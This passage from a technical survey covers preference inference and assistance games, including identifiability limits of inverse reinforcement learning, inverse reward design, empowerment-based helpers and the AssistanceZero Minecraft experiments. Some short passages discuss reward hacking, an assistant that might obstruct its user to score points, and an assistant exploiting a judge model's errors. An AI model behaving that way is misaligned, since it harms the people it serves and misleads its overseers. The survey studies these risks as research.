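The matrix $P_{\pi_A,\pi_H}$ contains the transition probabilities between states when both follow their policies. In $P_{\pi_A,b}$ the person makes move $b$ instead. The inverse matrix times $r$ gives the long-run value of every state, so the condition means that the person can't reach better states on average by switching to another move for one step. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies the condition whatever the person does. These degenerate solutions describe the same indifferent partner as the lemma about hidden rewards.

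Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Watching the person in different situations can remove more of it. Kleine Büning and colleagues imagine an agent that unlocks doors in a maze while a person heads for a target the agent doesn't know. Each choice of doors gives the person a different maze, and the inferred reward has to be consistent with the person's route through every one. They show that the agent can learn the reward efficiently if its policies have a large enough effect on what the person's moves lead to. But the agent still needs to know how the person chooses a route given a reward.

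Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and $p$ is a *planner* that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The assistant can see the whole policy $\pi = p(R)$, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Yet every reward is consistent with that policy, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$.

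Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, favours absurd pairs over realistic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to compute $\pi$, so it can't be much simpler than $\pi$. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. One describes a person who wants nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless. In another, the person earns a point for every move that $\pi$ prescribes and always takes the largest immediate reward. A realistic pair has to include much more information, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

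Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic pairs are more complex, but they don't prove it and they label it a conjecture. A compact theory of human psychology would weaken it. Another part of their result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Behaviour that fits a cook who likes tomatoes and plans well also fits a cook who hates tomatoes and plans as badly as possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols in any reasonable programming language, so an assistant can't use simplicity to work out whether the person loves tomatoes or hates them. Cross and colleagues cite this work in 2026 as showing that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences.

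Telling the person how long the walk to the tomatoes takes can separate a mistake from a preference only if we assume that people choose better when they know more. That assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from watching people. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, what the person does after hearing this is just another part of the policy. Someone who switches to onions may have corrected a mistake, or may love tomatoes and react perversely to good information.

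Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this "normative", because they define what counts as acting well. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been betting as though he holds it. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer could distinguish these by seeing whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only if the observer already knew which part of her thinking represented each. Watching her in other games would also help, but only with assumptions about how her aims and beliefs carry over.

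With a few such assumptions, an algorithm may be able to learn the rest from data. For example, assuming that people usually choose better actions over worse ones rules out the explanation that the cook hates tomatoes and always does the worst thing. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's mistakes, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. But behaviour can't confirm that the assumptions are right, and people don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

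### How much error in the human model is tolerable

Every usable human model is wrong to some extent, so what matters is how much its errors distort the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumed a Boltzmann person. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, the wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes a Boltzmann person infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

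Some irrationalities even made inference easier than with a perfectly rational person. The Boltzmann formula suggests one way this can happen. A perfect optimiser picks the onion whether it is worth slightly more than the tomato or twenty times more, so an observer can't infer the size of the difference from the choice. A noisy person picks the tomato less often as the difference grows, so an observer can estimate it from repeated choices.

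Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate when an algorithm has unlimited data. If a person takes every action at least occasionally but takes the best one most often, an algorithm that assumes the Boltzmann model finds a reward with the right optimal policies, whatever pattern the errors otherwise follow. This covers the clumsy novice who wants points and takes a tomato 40 per cent of the time, but not the cook who has misjudged the walk and usually takes a tomato.

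An assistant may also need to rank policies that aren't optimal, for example because its partner can't carry out the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model guarantees the correct ranking only if nothing but the value of $\beta$ is wrong. With the model that assumes perfect optimality, any error removes the guarantee.

A wrong discount factor causes more trouble than a wrong $\beta$. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and add this amount to the reward whenever the state changes from $s$ to $s'$:

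$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For a person with discount factor $\gamma$, these additions cancel over time, except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state. They don't change the person's behaviour, so the algorithm can't infer from that behaviour whether they are part of the reward. Suppose the algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.99, and $\Phi$ is 2,000 when the cook is holding an onion and zero otherwise. If the person's true discount factor is 0.98, the additions no longer cancel, and they leave $(0.99 - 0.98) \times 2{,}000$, or 20 points, for each step the cook holds an onion, even while standing still, which is as much as the cook earns for serving a soup.

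Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can be larger than the true reward no matter how close the two discount factors are. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a theorem to this effect in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies alike. If the discount factor is wrong at all, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the rewards are nearly unrelated. In their earlier paper, they had presumed that a small error would lead to similar optimal policies.

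The same holds if the algorithm is wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose it assumes that a cook who enters a crowded passage gets through half the time. Rewards of 1,000 points for getting through and −1,000 for getting stuck would then average zero. If the true chance is 51 per cent, each attempt is worth 20 points on average. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both problems affect a wide class of human models, and probably most of them.

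These theorems concern what an algorithm can guarantee, and a sensible algorithm might never infer a reward of thousands of points for holding an onion. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could remove the worst cases. For example, if the only unknowns are how much the person likes onion soup and tomato soup, the inferred reward cannot include points for holding an onion. But the restricted set has to include the true reward, and no combination of those two preferences describes a cook who mainly wants the agent to keep out of the way.

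Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they start with a negative result. For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the human model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This person differs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since a real person who often turns the wheel by 10 degrees will also often turn it by 10.1.

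Their positive result assumes that the inferred reward is described by a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the value of each soup. It also needs the probability of each action to respond smoothly to those numbers, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the value of tomato soup must never make someone who prefers it switch to onion soup. With $\theta^*$ for the true numbers and $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, the expected error is then at most proportional to the error in the human model:

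$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[d_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

The person's true policy is $\pi^*$, the assumed policy is $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ is larger when the probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound, so a more accurate human model should lead to better inferences. Hong and colleagues also tested this with simulated biases and with recordings of people playing a lunar landing game, and found that small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

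The bound is reassuring only when the model's error is small. If the assistant assumes that score-seekers take a tomato 10 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.31 nats for a novice who takes one 40 per cent of the time. It is 1.76 nats for a cook who has misjudged the walk and takes one 90 per cent of the time, so the bound is more than five times looser for the cook.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to the measure of error, because it treats a very weak liking for tomatoes and a very weak dislike as close, even though maximising one would make an assistant do the opposite of maximising the other. Confusing the two matters little if the person hardly cares about tomatoes. But someone who cares a great deal and acts almost at random behaves in the same way, because the Boltzmann formula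 depends only on $\beta$ times the value of each action. An assistant may therefore get the direction of a strong preference wrong when the person's choices are too random to show it.

The Boltzmann model seems adequate for a person whose mistakes look like noise and whose possible aims the designer can list. It is much less safe for people who repeatedly make the same mistake, which is often when they most need help.

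### Treating the stated reward as evidence

An assistant can also learn what a person wants from the stated reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that reward as evidence about the intended objective, reliable only for the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests a reward for this only in places with dirt and grass, and forgets that the robot might meet lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may then drive through lava because that is the shortest route.

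They assume that Alice chooses rewards roughly as a Boltzmann person chooses actions. The better a reward makes the robot behave in her test environment, judged by what she really wants, the more likely she is to write it down:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,\big]\Big).$$

The weights $\tilde w$ define the stated reward, $w^*$ defines the intended objective, and $\tilde M$ is the test environment. The robot's path is $\xi$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts features of the path, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. A larger $\beta$ means the robot relies more on Alice's skill at writing rewards.

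Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible objective. Since the test environment has no lava, an objective that heavily penalises lava explains Alice's reward just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns that Alice prefers dirt to grass, but remains as uncertain about lava as before.

Uncertainty about the reward has no effect if the robot maximises the expected reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step loses the robot 1 point and it considers lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. It can take a six-step route that crosses one square of lava or a ten-step route that avoids it.

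| Weight on lava | Short path through lava | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 10 | 4 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |

The short path has the better average, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the path with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \; \min_{w} \; w^\top \phi(\xi).$$

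The worst case is −16 for the short path and −10 for the long one, so the robot takes the long path. In simulations, robots that planned cautiously mostly avoided lava, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. They did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and the target. They then had to use a weighted sum of the raw numbers to explain behaviour that was based on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about the weights.

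The same method can prevent some reward hacking. In another experiment, two sensors always agreed in Alice's environment, but later they disagreed about whether a square was grass or the target. Her reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in her tests. The cautious robot therefore went to a square that both sensors reported as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold. If most of the environment is new, the robot may do very little. Its behaviour then depends on an arbitrary reference point. If the designer sets the value of the starting position to zero under every set of weights, an uncertain robot tends to stay put. If the reference point is the robot's typical behaviour in testing, the robot tries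 to repeat that behaviour. The second reference point worked best in their simulations, which they attribute partly to the new environments being similar to the old ones.

The method also depends on the true objective being among those the robot considers. If the robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three probably can't express what Alice wants. The designer can still write a simple reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the robot may consider a wider range of objectives than the designer chose from. Mistakes that appear during testing are more serious. If a vacuum robot dumps dirt in the test environment to clean it up again, and the designer keeps the reward, the method treats that decision as evidence that the designer wanted the dumping.

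In the tomato kitchen, inverse reward design could help with a specification error but not with a preference difference. Suppose the designer tested the 20-point reward only in kitchens with onions. An agent that finds a tomato dispenser can't tell whether tomato soup is also worth 20 points, worth nothing or harmful, so it plans for the worst and cooks onions. That caution is sensible if a diner might be allergic to tomatoes, but it leaves the tomato cook no better off than the original onion agent did. The agent would still have to learn what this cook wants from the cook, because the designer's reward doesn't include that information.

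### Helping without inferring the goal

Another approach is to increase a person's ability to affect their environment, whatever their goal. *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment", 2020) trains an assistant to do this. For instance, a robot might open doors so that the person can reach more places, without needing to know where they want to go.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops this for larger environments. It measures influence by mutual information, which is how much knowing the person's current action helps to predict a future state. The assistant maximises

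$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, I(a_t^H;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $\pi_R$ is the assistant's policy, $a_t^H$ is the person's action and $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. Suppose a person can turn left or right but both doors are locked, so they end up in the same place either way. Their action then gives 0 bits of information about the future. If the assistant unlocks both doors, and the person goes through each of them half the time and stays in the room beyond, the action gives 1 bit.

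Because the assistant never infers a reward, it can't wrongly conclude that someone who likes tomatoes dislikes them. The researchers found that it outperformed earlier methods on synthetic tests, and they also used it in Overcooked. The approach fits with McDonald and Gonzalez's finding that people enjoyed having control over a partner, though that isn't quite the same as control over outcomes.

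More influence also helps people get what they want under certain conditions. The 2024 paper proves that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, its objective provides a lower bound on the square of the average reward people receive. The proof assumes that people act roughly according to the Boltzmann model, that every state is reachable, and that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so that a kitchen full of spilled soup is as likely to be someone's goal as a finished meal. Because the average covers all these goals, the result doesn't guarantee anything for a person with one particular goal.

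Keeping the passages clear and both ingredients within reach helps someone who wants tomato soup. But when the pot already holds two tomatoes, adding the third may help most. This gives the person the soup they want but takes the decision away from them. Leaving the pot alone preserves their influence, because their next move then decides whether the soup succeeds or fails. Which action scores higher depends on what else the person could do with the time saved, not on whether they want the soup.

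The measure also depends on how varied the person's actions are. Someone who goes through the left door nine times out of ten has at most 0.47 bits of influence at that point, and someone who always goes left has none, even if reaching the room behind that door matters a great deal to them. An assistant could therefore score higher by creating situations in which people are undecided than by helping someone who has already decided.

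Giving a person more influence can also make their mistakes easier. If a cook has misjudged the walk to the tomatoes, a clear path makes it easier to fetch them, and the assistant has no basis for treating this as an error. Other people want fewer decisions to make. A cook who needs forty meals by noon would probably prefer an assistant that makes twenty of them to one that keeps every option open.

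## Assistance games, in which only the person knows the objective

To make twenty of the forty meals, an assistant has to find out which meals the cook wants. An assistance game treats learning what the person wants and helping them as a single problem. Unlike in hidden-utility self-play, the assistant receives the same reward as the person, even though it can't see what that reward is.

The game starts with a random draw of a first state $s_1$ and a set of reward parameters $\theta$. The parameters describe what the person wants, such as a kind of soup, the plan of a house or the tests that a program has to pass. Both players know how likely each $\theta$ is, but only the person learns which one came up. They then act together for $T$ steps. At step $t$ both receive the same reward, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)$, and their joint return is

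$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right].$$

The person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ can depend on $\theta$, but the assistant's policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$ can depend only on the history $h_t$, which contains the states and both players' actions so far. The history excludes rewards because an assistant that saw 20 points awarded for a tomato soup would learn about $\theta$ without having to understand the person. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *AssistanceZero* and treat the hidden-goal model and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as earlier names for the same game.

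Inside the game, the designer's objective can't conflict with the user's, since the only reward is the user's. But the designer still decides which values of $\theta$ are possible, how likely each one is and, in practice, how a simulated person behaves during training. The designer can make mistakes in these choices instead of in the reward.

### Learning and helping at the same time

In the more common approach, a system first learns a reward from the person's behaviour or feedback, then maximises it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares this approach with assistance and argues that a single policy for both learning and acting has an advantage, because it can consider how its actions affect what it will learn.

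An assistant has to fetch a dish and a vegetable for a soup, and each trip takes five steps. At step 5 the person will pick up an onion or a tomato, which reveals which soup they want. A system that learns before acting waits until then and finishes at step 15. A system that guesses the vegetable finishes at step 10 if it is right and step 15 if it is wrong. The best assistant fetches the dish first, since both soups need one, then fetches the right vegetable, and always finishes at step 10. It also has no reason to find out anything that wouldn't change what it does.

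The two-phase approach is a special case of the game. In what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call apprenticeship, the person demonstrates a task and the robot then works alone. The robot gets no further information in the second phase, and they prove that its best policy is to maximise the reward for the average $\theta$ under its beliefs. The same averaging sent a robot across the lava in the earlier example. Uncertainty makes such a robot more careful only while it can still learn.

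### Teaching with paperclips and staples

Even in the apprenticeship version, the person may do better by teaching than by acting on their own preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a person who values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$, where every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

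Suppose the person ignores the robot and makes whichever item is more valuable. If the person makes two staples, the robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5. The robot's average estimate of $\theta$ is then 0.25, at which 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. The person makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, and the robot responds with 50 of each.

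Now take a person with $\theta = 0.49$, who likes staples very slightly better. The two possible choices lead to these totals:

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By giving up 0.02 points, the person gains about 4. In general, two staples lead to a total of $92(1 - \theta)$, while one of each leads to 51 whatever $\theta$ is. One of each is at least as good when

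$$51 \ge 92(1 - \theta), \quad \text{or} \quad \theta \ge \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

The same comparison with two paperclips gives $51 \ge 92\theta$, or $\theta \le 51/92 \approx 0.554$. The person should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. A robot that expects this still has no reason to change its responses. When it sees two staples, it now estimates $\theta$ at about 0.22, which makes 90 staples an even better choice, and when it sees one of each, it estimates 0.5.

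Teaching matters in this example only for the 11 per cent of people in the middle range. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, it raises the total from 69.0 to 69.27, and a robot that knew $\theta$ could raise it only to 69.28. The example shows that a good partner will sometimes depart from their own immediate preference, but it doesn't show that the gain is usually large. It also shows that an algorithm can go wrong if it assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. A person with $\theta = 0.49$ who makes one of each isn't making a mistake, and an observer who reads the choice as indifference still chooses the best response, despite getting the preference slightly wrong.

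Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid world, with 500 randomly drawn rewards. A simulated person steered a robot for half the time, and the robot then carried on alone from a random position. An expert who ignored the robot's need to learn went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher visited other rewarding places too, which earned less reward during the demonstration but gave the robot a better picture of the whole grid. Robots taught this way lost less reward in the second half. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the person's choices to be moderately noisy, because such choices reveal more about the reward than random or perfect ones.

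*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes the same incentive for the person to act informatively. But informative actions help only if both sides interpret them in the same way. Suppose the paperclip robot has learned to read two staples as a request for paperclips. Someone who values only paperclips then gets 90 points by making two staples and 2 points by making two paperclips, so they will make staples, which confirms the robot's reading. This reversed code is an equilibrium, and it scores almost as well as the obvious code. But if the person uses the obvious code and the robot uses the reversed one, the robot responds to two paperclips by making 90 staples, which are worthless to that person. A shared objective therefore doesn't remove the problem of mismatched conventions that made self-play agents fail in the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their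 optimal pair of policies is the best the person and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, and leave the problem of how to coordinate to future work.

### Why these games are hard to solve

If the person follows a fixed policy, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that can't see part of the state, in this case $\theta$. POMDPs are difficult to solve, and the problem is harder still if the person teaches, because their best move then depends on how the assistant will interpret it.

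Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a POMDP can represent this case as well. They imagine a coordinator who can't see $\theta$ and instructs both players. At each step the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a complete rule for the person, which specifies an action for every possible $\theta$. This is much easier than the general problem of two agents with private information, since the only thing the coordinator has to keep track of, apart from the visible state, is the robot's belief about $\theta$. But the number of choices at each step is

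$$|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|} \, |\mathcal{A}^R|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}^H|$ and $|\mathcal{A}^R|$ are the numbers of actions and $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible objectives.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid considering most of the coordinator's choices. In their example, a person and a robot prepare either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one of the three ingredients or nothing. The coordinator therefore has $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ choices with two recipes, and would have about 4.2 million with ten.

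Their method relies on the fact that the person knows everything. A plan $\sigma$ for the robot specifies its next action $a^R$ and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each move the person might make in reply. Once the algorithm has fixed such a plan, it can work out the best move for a person who wants soup, and for one who wants a sandwich, without trying every combination. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates the value of the plan in each state as

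$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s') \, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

The state $s$ includes $\theta$, and $T$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. The maximum replaces the search over rules, so only the robot's four actions are left to search, however many recipes there are. For ten recipes, this divides the work in each step by about a million, and Malik and colleagues prove that the change preserves the solution.

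The same change removes the need to assume that the person is perfectly rational. The algorithm can average over the person's moves instead of taking the maximum, weighting each move by how likely the person is to make it given its value. The Boltzmann model is one way to set those weights. This still describes the person only if they respond, at least roughly, to the robot's plan.

In the solutions, people take actions that look inefficient but give the robot better information about what they want. This is probably because both recipes need bread and meat, so someone who wants soup reveals little by starting with bread and can show their goal immediately by starting with tomatoes instead. If people who want soup always start with tomatoes, the robot can also infer from a first portion of bread that the person wants a sandwich.

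Other researchers replaced exact planning with reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), two simulated agents collect objects. Collecting an object of one class earns a point, collecting any other object loses a point, and the assistant has to learn the right class from the other agent. When moving carried a penalty, the assistant earned more of the shared reward than the agent it was helping. But according to Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistance games studied before theirs had only around ten or fewer possible objectives, and often took place in small grids with goals such as collecting lemons.

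### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger game in which a person sees the plan of a house in Minecraft but an assistant doesn't. The world is an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. That allows about $10^{400}$ possible goals and over 20,000 actions, although most actions aren't available at any given moment. The goals come from a collection of houses that people had built, and the researchers kept some back for testing.

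The shared reward at each step is $d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$, where $d(s, \theta)$ is the smallest number of blocks the players must place or break to finish the house. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, whoever places it.

Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this task. An assistant that is 40 per cent sure a block is right loses 0.2 points on average by placing it, so it should wait. Early in training the assistant can't predict anything, so almost every block it places loses a point, and it learns to do nothing before it learns what people build. It also has to separate the effect of its own moves from the effect of the person's, because the reward includes both. The basic version built none of the house, and the best of many variants built 7 per cent.

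Some of those variants rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which made the reward less noisy. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Such an assistant would infer the person's plan correctly and still obstruct the person. The shared reward removes that motive because a correct block counts the same whoever places it.

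AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The reward-parameter head gives, for each position in the grid, a probability for every type of block in the finished house.
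- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

Before moving, the program simulates many continuations of the game. It tries an action for the assistant, draws the person's action from the fourth head and works out the resulting state. It can't look up the reward, because that depends on the hidden plan, so it averages over the predictions of the third head:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) \, \hat p(\theta \mid h').$$

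Here $h'$ is the history after both actions. If the third head gives a 70 per cent chance of brick in an empty position, placing brick there is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points. The simulation continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. The program passes this estimate back to the earlier moves and explores the promising ones more often. During training, the policy head learns to imitate the results of the search well enough that the finished assistant does as well without searching.

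Training also needs a simulated person, and the researchers had only 18 recorded games to build one from. In these, five people built houses, half the time alone and half the time with an experienced player who couldn't see the plan. Models that maximised the reward built far too fast, finishing almost the whole house in ten minutes, whereas the real people finished 80 per cent. A model cloned from the recordings predicted individual moves much better but finished only 41 per cent, apparently because small errors accumulated. The researchers settled on a mixture called piKL, which searches for useful moves but favours those that are likely according to the cloned model, and it finished 75 per cent. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models performed worst, which supports the earlier warning about assuming that people are rational or only noisily so.

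In tests with a cloned human model, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The human model took 158 actions, down from 200 when it built alone, and the pair finished 80 per cent of the house instead of 71. The table compares the assistants when tested with the piKL human model, and includes the average helpfulness rating from 16 real people on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human model's actions | Rating by people |
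|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 245 | |
| Pretrained to predict human moves | 2.3% | 240 | |
| Fine-tuned on an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | | | 4.0 |

Each person practised on a house, then built it four more times, once alone and once with each of the three assistants they rated. The order varied between people, and nobody knew which assistant they had. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were also impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. A broken block is evidence about the person's plan, so the assistant needed no special rule for corrections, though accepting a correction to one wall is a much smaller matter than accepting being switched off.

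The gap between 3.1 and 1.7 makes the comparison with fine-tuning look more conclusive than it is. The fine-tuned assistant learned first from 10,000 games played by a cloned human model, then from recordings of the expert assistant in only nine games. AssistanceZero practised in simulation with a reward computed from the true plan. The amount and kind of training may therefore explain much of the gap. They can't explain all of it, since proximal policy optimisation had the same kind of practice and failed, but the experiment doesn't show how a fine-tuned assistant would do with thousands of expert examples.

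The researchers also had no RLHF baseline. They argue that RLHF is hard to apply in Minecraft because it usually relies on people comparing single responses, and more than half of an assistant's actions in the game are movements. Without seeing what came next, nobody can say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. This is a fair reason to leave out the comparison, but without it the experiment can't show that assistance games work better than RLHF.

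Laidlaw and colleagues hope to apply the approach to language models, where it might reward an assistant for asking clarifying questions. One language model would play a person with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the true goal and not on the person's feedback. That holds in Minecraft, where a program compares the house with the plan. But a language model's judgment is a proxy for the true goal, and an assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Hidden tests for a piece of code would be harder to fool, but the person may want things the tests don't check.

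### What an efficient learner can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee about how close it gets to the best possible assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) proves such a guarantee for a simpler game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the person sees their current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

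A policy for the person assigns an action to each preference, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to each of the person's actions. *Assistance regret* compares the rewards that the two actually earn with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, scaled by a factor $\alpha$:

$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}).$$

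Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for which this regret grows more slowly than $T$ when $\alpha$ is $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63. If the best pair would earn 8,000 points over 10,000 rounds, the benchmark is about 63% of that, or 5,057 points. As the number of rounds grows, any shortfall between the algorithms' average reward per round and the benchmark's shrinks toward zero.

A menu example shows where the factor comes from. The assistant's policy links each action the person can take to one response, and the person chooses the action whose response best suits their current preference. Suppose there are two actions, three soups and six equally common wishes. Soup A satisfies wishes 2 to 5, soup B satisfies 1 to 3, and soup C satisfies 4 to 6. The best menu has B and C and satisfies all six wishes. An algorithm that adds the most useful soup first starts with A, which satisfies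 four. Adding B or C then satisfies only one more, for a total of five.

This greedy method has a guaranteed minimum performance because each new item adds less as the menu grows. With $k$ buttons, each step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best menu. After $k$ steps, at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the gap remains, which approaches $1/e$, or 37 per cent, as $k$ grows. In the full game, pressing a button can itself have consequences, as making two staples does, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method with the same factor.

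Trying every pair of policies would find the best one, but with 20 preferences, five actions for the person and ten for the assistant, there are about $10^{19}$ pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the best pair's value unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be intractable. The limit applies even if one program controls both players, so it doesn't come from a failure to communicate. But it concerns the worst case. Most menus people actually need may be easy to find, and an assistant may provide more than 63 per cent of the possible help.

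Communication affects how fast the players learn. In the general version, the person's algorithm works out what a single program controlling both players would do, and plays the person's part. The assistant tries responses and learns from the rewards what each action means. The person should therefore rarely change what their actions mean, and the assistant should adapt quickly when they do. Regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, then grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. To cut that average to a tenth, the players need about 10,000 times as many rounds. If they agree beforehand on a table that translates sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, regret grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, and they need only about 100 times as many. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on $T^{1/2}$.

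The bounds are loose for any realistic number of rounds. If the person has five actions, the assistant has ten, and the unstated constants are set to 1, the first bound drops below one point per round only after about three trillion rounds, and the second after about 200 million. These are worst-case limits, so real learners may be far quicker, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

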